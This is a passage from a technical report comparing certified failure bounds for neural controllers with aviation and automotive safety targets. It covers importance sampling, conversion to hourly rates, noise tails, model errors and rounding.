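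Rare-event simulation reduces this cost by making failures more common and correcting for it afterwards. In importance sampling, the experimenter changes the probabilities and gives each run a weight that undoes the change. For the walker, we can swap the two probabilities, so that it steps up with probability 0.7. Each upward step then multiplies the weight by 3/7, and each downward step by 7/3. Any run from 2 to 10 has eight more upward than downward steps, so its weight is

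$$(3/7)^8 \approx 0.00114.$$

About 82% of the modified runs reach 10, and $0.82 \times 0.00114$ gives the true probability of 0.093%. Estimating this probability with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 23 modified runs, compared with about 107,500 ordinary ones.

Splitting divides the path to failure into stages without changing the probabilities. The experimenter starts many runs at 2, copies those that reach 4 before 0, continues the copies to see which reach 6, and so on. For the walker, the chances of completing the four stages are 15.5%, 17.9%, 18.3% and 18.4%. Each is easy to estimate, and their product is again 0.093%. For a pendulum, the trained certificate could define the stages, since its value indicates how close a state is to failure.

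These methods could show whether the true failure rate on the 99.9999% benchmarks is near one in a million or far below it, but they can't prove that it is zero. With bounded noise, splitting might stall at a stage that no run completes, either because failure is impossible or because the runs didn't find a path to it. Determining which would require a worst-case analysis.

The estimates also depend on which failures the simulation samples. For example, a pendulum can fall to either side. If the modified disturbances push it only to the left, the simulation may miss nearly every failure on the right, and the estimated standard error may not reflect the omission.

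## Distance from aviation and automotive safety targets

Comparing a certified value with the true failure rate shows how loose the value is, but not whether it is good enough for use. Aviation and road-vehicle rules contain hourly rates that can serve as a standard, but a certificate gives a probability per run, so the units must be converted first. The comparison also depends on what each number covers, because the aviation and hardware targets were not set with a learned controller's errors in mind.

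### One in a billion per flight hour

US law requires any catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft, to be "extremely improbable". *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on assessing the systems of large aeroplanes, defines this as an average probability on the order of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour or less, where "on the order of" allows up to three times that value. Its terms match those of the European regulator EASA, and Sofema Aviation (2024), a training company, repeats EASA's $10^{-9}$ wording.

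A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 90 million flight hours. At a rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour, the expected number of occurrences over the fleet's life is 0.09.

The limit of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that the aircraft's systems caused about 10% of them, which gave $10^{-7}$ per hour for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of $10^{-9}$. The limit therefore applies to each condition separately, and the FAA does not treat it as a goal for the accident rate.

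A "failure" in this guidance means that a component no longer works as intended. Mistakes in requirements, design or implementation are "errors", which can cause failures but do not count as failures. If a neural controller runs exactly as its designers built it and flies the aircraft into the ground after an unusual gust, no component has failed, and the mistake is an error in the design. The FAA expects manufacturers to find such errors through development assurance, which does not produce a failure probability. It is a planned process of checking requirements, design and software, and it becomes stricter as the possible consequences become worse.

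A design that meets the numerical target must also have no single failure that would be catastrophic, however improbable that failure is. For conditions the aircraft is designed to handle, such as landing in very poor visibility, the analysis should usually assume a probability of 1, although the guidance lists accepted lower values for some conditions. A reach-avoid certificate instead averages over all disturbances, weighting each by its probability under the plant model.

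### Targets for road vehicles

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of electronics in road vehicles. It assigns each hazard an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), of which ASIL D is the strictest. According to a table by the chip maker Texas Instruments (2020), the standard limits random hardware failures to $10^{-8}$ per hour at ASIL D and $10^{-7}$ per hour at ASIL B and C. *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF) in the New Version* (2018) describes this failure rate as an average over the system's operating life.

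ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011) excludes a system's nominal performance from its scope, and gives adaptive cruise control as an example. The hardware target applies if a faulty memory chip corrupts a network's weights and the car accelerates into the one ahead, but not if the network causes the same collision with the correct weights.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to show that a vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, including the risk that a system with no fault misses an obstacle. A footnote gives $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation as a possible criterion, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. At that rate, 10,000 vehicles each operating 4,000 hours a year would be involved in four deaths a year.

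This number is not a legal limit, because the manufacturer defines its own criterion and has to justify it. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, call the footnote "merely one example" and mention deaths per kilometre or per trip as alternatives. The European Commission's March 2026 amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, adds rules for automated valet parking and does not change the footnote.

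Both regulations also contain requirements that are not stated as probabilities. An automated vehicle must avoid hitting a car ahead that brakes as hard as it can, and a self-parking car must avoid colliding with anything in its path. A worst-case proof fits such requirements better than a certified probability.

### From runs to hours

Suppose a controller carries out one reach-avoid task every ten seconds, and each episode starts in the certificate's initial set. With 360 episodes per hour and a certified failure bound of $q$ per episode, the expected number of failures per hour is at most $360q$. As with chained certificates, the bound holds regardless of how the previous episode went, as long as the new disturbances follow the plant model.

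The last three columns show how many times the allowed failure rate exceeds each target.

| Certified probability | Failures allowed per hour | EU example, $10^{-7}$ | ASIL D hardware, $10^{-8}$ | Catastrophic condition, $10^{-9}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36 | 360 million | 3.6 billion | 36 billion |
| 95% | 18 | 180 million | 1.8 billion | 18 billion |
| 99.99% | 0.036 | 360,000 | 3.6 million | 36 million |
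| 99.9999% | 0.00036 | 3,600 | 36,000 | 360,000 |

Even the highest certified probability allows 3.6 failures in 10,000 hours, or about one a year for an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year.

The table treats every failure as the event that the target limits, which is too strict for the EU example. If one failure in 100 killed someone, $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour would correspond to $10^{-5}$ failures per hour. The failure rate allowed by the 99.9999% certificate would then exceed the target by a factor of 36 instead of 3,600. The benchmarks don't model the consequences of entering the unsafe set, so they can't be used to determine the right conversion.

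### How the episode length changes the result

The choice of ten seconds strongly affects the comparison with $10^{-9}$ per hour, as shown below for a failure bound of one in a million per episode.

| Episode length | Episodes per hour | Failures allowed per hour | Multiple of $10^{-9}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 3,600 | 0.0036 | 3.6 million |
| 10 seconds | 360 | 0.00036 | 360,000 |
| 1 minute | 60 | 0.00006 | 60,000 |
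| 1 hour | 1 | 0.000001 | 1,000 |

A certificate with no time limit doesn't determine the episode length, which depends on how long the controller takes to reach the target. If two controllers have the same certified probability and one takes twice as long, the slower one has half the hourly failure bound. This difference comes from dividing the same failure probability by a longer time and doesn't mean the slower controller is safer.

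When a risk exists only during one phase of flight, such as landing, FAA guidance applies the limit per flight instead of averaging the risk over the flight's duration. A neural controller used only for the last ten seconds of a landing would have to meet a limit of $10^{-9}$ per landing. A one-in-a-million bound would be 1,000 times that limit, however long the flight was.

Hourly failure rates are harder to calculate for continuous tasks. The pendulum's guarantee ends when the rod first enters the target, and noise can push it out again. The equations imply steps of 0.05 seconds, so the rod could leave and re-enter the target up to ten times a second. Each departure starts a new episode, so there could be up to 36,000 episodes an hour. At that rate, even if the rod always landed back in the initial set, the certificate would allow 0.036 failures an hour, 100 times as many as with ten-second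 episodes. A certificate that covers staying in the target would remove the need to count departures.

### Cruise control in under a second

For the cruise-control benchmark of Bacci and Parker, the best failure bound is 3.1% over seven steps, which last at most 0.84 seconds in total. An hour contains at least 4,286 such periods, so the bound allows at least 130 collisions per hour. If every collision were fatal, this rate would be 1.3 billion times the EU's example criterion.

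This figure is only a conversion and doesn't predict how the car would behave. After seven steps, the car may no longer be in the set of starting states, in which case the bound doesn't cover the next seven.

The benchmark also falls short of the EU's rules. In its worst starting state, the car is 0.75 seconds from a collision that its weak brakes can't prevent. The EU regulation assumes brakes six times as strong for vehicles whose occupants wear seat belts. With such brakes, the car would need about 2.3 of the 3 metres between it and the lead car to avoid the collision, including the distance lost before the brakes reach full force. When another vehicle cuts in at a closing speed of 20 kilometres per hour (5.6 metres per second), the European Commission requires the automated vehicle to avoid a collision that is more than 0.71 seconds away. For a car with normal brakes, the benchmark's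 worst start would be easier than a cut-in at that limit.

### What a certificate for one in a billion would need

With ten-second episodes, a target of $10^{-9}$ per hour requires a failure bound of about $2.8 \times 10^{-12}$ per episode. The table shows what each target would require of a logRASM. The last column gives the logRASM's lowest possible Lipschitz constant for the pendulum.

| Target per hour | Failure bound per 10-second episode | logRASM level in unsafe states | Minimum $L_V$, pendulum |
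|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value certified so far (0.00036) | $10^{-6}$ | 13.8 | 46 |
| $10^{-7}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{-10}$ | 22.0 | 73 |
| $10^{-8}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{-11}$ | 24.3 | 81 |
| $10^{-9}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{-12}$ | 26.6 | 89 |

Going from one in a million to the aviation target therefore makes the certificate about twice as steep. A uniform grid for the pendulum would grow from about 1.3 million to 4.9 million points. The controller would also have to counteract the noise a little more strongly. In the one-dimensional example with disturbances of up to 0.02, it would have to move the state back by an average of 0.0029 per step instead of 0.0015.

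All of this looks feasible for a system with two state variables, although nobody has published an attempt. If the noise is bounded, a worst-case proof that the controller never fails would meet any target.

Better certificates could therefore close the numerical gap for small models. But the result would apply only to the model, and at these probabilities the modeling assumptions are far less certain than the proof.

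### The tails of the noise

The proof by Badings and colleagues requires bounded disturbances, but real wind has no agreed maximum. An engineer can still choose a limit, prove the certificate for disturbances up to that limit, and add the probability that the wind exceeds it to the failure bound.

A ten-second pendulum episode has 200 steps with two disturbances each, so there are 400 chances to exceed the limit. If the disturbances are Gaussian, a limit of about 6.0 standard deviations keeps the total probability of exceeding it below one in a million. Keeping that probability below $2.8 \times 10^{-12}$ requires a limit of about 7.8 standard deviations, a modest increase that the controller might well handle.

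The limit would have to be much higher if the distribution had heavier tails. For a double exponential distribution with the same standard deviation, it would be 23 standard deviations instead of 7.8. If an engineer wrongly assumed that this noise was Gaussian and set the limit at 7.8, about 0.65% of episodes would contain a disturbance beyond it. The certificate wouldn't cover those episodes, though the controller might still handle many of them.

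Measurements can test a disturbance limit set at one in a million episodes, but not one set at the aviation target of $2.8 \times 10^{-12}$ per episode. An episode that exceeds the one-in-a-million limit should occur about once in 2,800 hours, and a few aircraft can record that many hours in a year. An episode that exceeds the aviation limit should occur about once in a billion hours, so the shape of the disturbance distribution's tail that far out has to come from physics or extrapolation.

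The model also draws a new, independent disturbance at every step, whereas a real gust can last for many steps. Ten near-maximum disturbances in a row have a probability of about $10^{-23}$ if they are independent, but 0.005 if a single gust causes them all. This difference may not matter for a certified probability of 95%, but it can determine whether a system meets a target failure probability of one in a trillion.

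### Errors in the plant model

Some errors in the equations are easy to allow for. If the real next state always lies within a distance $\delta$ of the predicted one, the value of a logRASM differs by at most $L_V\delta$ between the two, so a verifier can add that amount to the required decrease. In the one-dimensional example, with an error of up to 0.001 per step, the controller has to move the state back by 0.0039 instead of 0.0029.

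It is much harder to show that the error always stays within $\delta$. Say that engineers are 99.9% sure of the limit, and that if they are wrong, the controller fails once per 1,000 hours. Their overall expected failure rate is then at least

$$0.001 \times 0.001 = 10^{-6} \text{ per hour},$$

which is 1,000 times the aviation target. Improving the certificate from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-12}$ per hour would leave this figure almost unchanged. Only more evidence about the plant, or a controller that fails less often when the model is wrong, would reduce it.

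The plant models in these benchmarks also leave out the failures that the hardware targets cover, such as a motor burning out, a sensor freezing or a computer stopping. If the controller depends on a single computer that just meets the ASIL D target, hardware alone may contribute up to $10^{-8}$ failures per hour, ten times the limit for a catastrophic condition. The FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures rules out that design in any case. A model of a redundant system would need extra states to track which components still work, and different dynamics for each combination of working components.

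### Rounding and software errors

The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In single precision, a common number format for neural networks, a success probability of $1 - 2.8 \times 10^{-12}$ is stored as exactly 1. A program that calculates the required level from that number would divide by zero, but calculating it from the failure probability avoids this.

Rounding in the check itself is less obvious. Near a value of 26, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about two millionths apart, and a network's output results from thousands of rounded operations. If the decrease condition passes by less than the accumulated error, it may be false. A verifier can rule this out by rounding every bound in the unfavourable direction, or by requiring an extra margin larger than the error. The certificate is on a logarithmic scale, so such a margin has little effect on the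 failure bound. An error of 0.001 in the logRASM's level changes the bound by only 0.1%.

The controller on the machine must also match the one in the proof. Suppose a motor accepts 8-bit commands, which divide the range from −1 to 1 into 255 equal steps. Rounding then changes the pendulum's action by up to 0.0039 and its next velocity by up to 0.031, which is more than the plant model's largest velocity disturbance of 0.02. With 16-bit commands, the velocity changes by only about 0.0001. The verifier can include the rounding in the plant model, but only if the engineers know about it.

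Ordinary mistakes in theorems and code are probably a bigger risk than rounding. One of the published bounds for UniQQ can be false, and StarV calculated a probability of 9.1 in a million where sampling gave 0.4. A program with, say, a 1% chance of accepting an invalid certificate cannot support a claim of a one-in-a-billion failure rate. A second, independently written checker would help, because the certificate is a fixed function that anyone can check again. The aviation software standards that the FAA recognises already address this problem through tool qualification, which means showing that a tool is reliable enough for its task.

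### The cost of a more realistic model

Raising the certified probability increases the number of grid points more in systems with more state variables. If going from one in a million to the aviation target requires a certificate 1.93 times as steep, a uniform grid needs 1.93 times as many points along each axis. This multiplies the total number of points by 3.7 in two dimensions, 14 in four and about 2,600 in twelve. The twelve-dimensional grid was already far too large before this increase.

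The remedies for the other problems add dimensions as well. The state has to include the current wind to represent a gust that lasts, and it has to include mass and motor strength for one certificate to cover a range of both. The two-dimensional pendulum would then have five state variables. With only 20 grid points along each of the three new axes, the verifier would have 8,000 times as much to check, so a round of verification that takes 20 seconds would take almost two days.

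Leaving variables out keeps the proof manageable, but the simplified plant model must then be shown to be close enough to the real system. For example, a certificate for the four-variable drone model, which omits tilt and rotation, covers a real drone only if someone can bound their effect. The limit on state dimension may therefore be the hardest to overcome, since it determines how realistic a model the verifier can handle.

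### Loose bounds and unsafe controllers

The factor of 360,000 compares a target with the highest failure rate that the certificate allows. The pendulum controller's actual failure rate may be far lower or even zero, so the factor is not evidence that the controller would fail 360,000 times too often.

The certificates so far don't establish whether the certified controllers meet the aviation target, because safe and unsafe controllers alike can receive a loose bound or none at all. Showing that a controller is unsafe takes other evidence, such as simulated failures or a proved upper bound on its success probability. Simulation can't easily show that a controller meets the target, since it would take three billion hours without a failure to support a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour with 95% confidence.

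Regulators don't expect a single calculation to prove that other equipment meets such targets either. The US rule for propellers, which CustomsMobile reproduces, states that "absolute proof is not possible" for probabilities around $10^{-8}$ per flight hour. It relies instead on engineering judgment, previous experience, and sound design and testing. Requiring complete proof for a neural controller would therefore set a stricter standard than the one for propellers.

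A certificate could instead support one part of a larger safety case. Suppose a simple backup controller takes over when the neural controller fails, and itself fails to recover in one of 10,000 such cases. The neural controller could then fail $10^{-5}$ times per hour and the two together would still meet the target of $10^{-9}$ per hour. With ten-second episodes, this requires a failure bound of $2.8 \times 10^{-8}$ per episode, or a logRASM level of 17.4. The one-in-a-million certificate's bound is 36 times too high.

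The two probabilities can be multiplied only if the backup's recovery probability holds in the situations where the neural controller fails. A gust strong enough to make the neural controller fail may also be too strong for the backup. The FAA counts failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.
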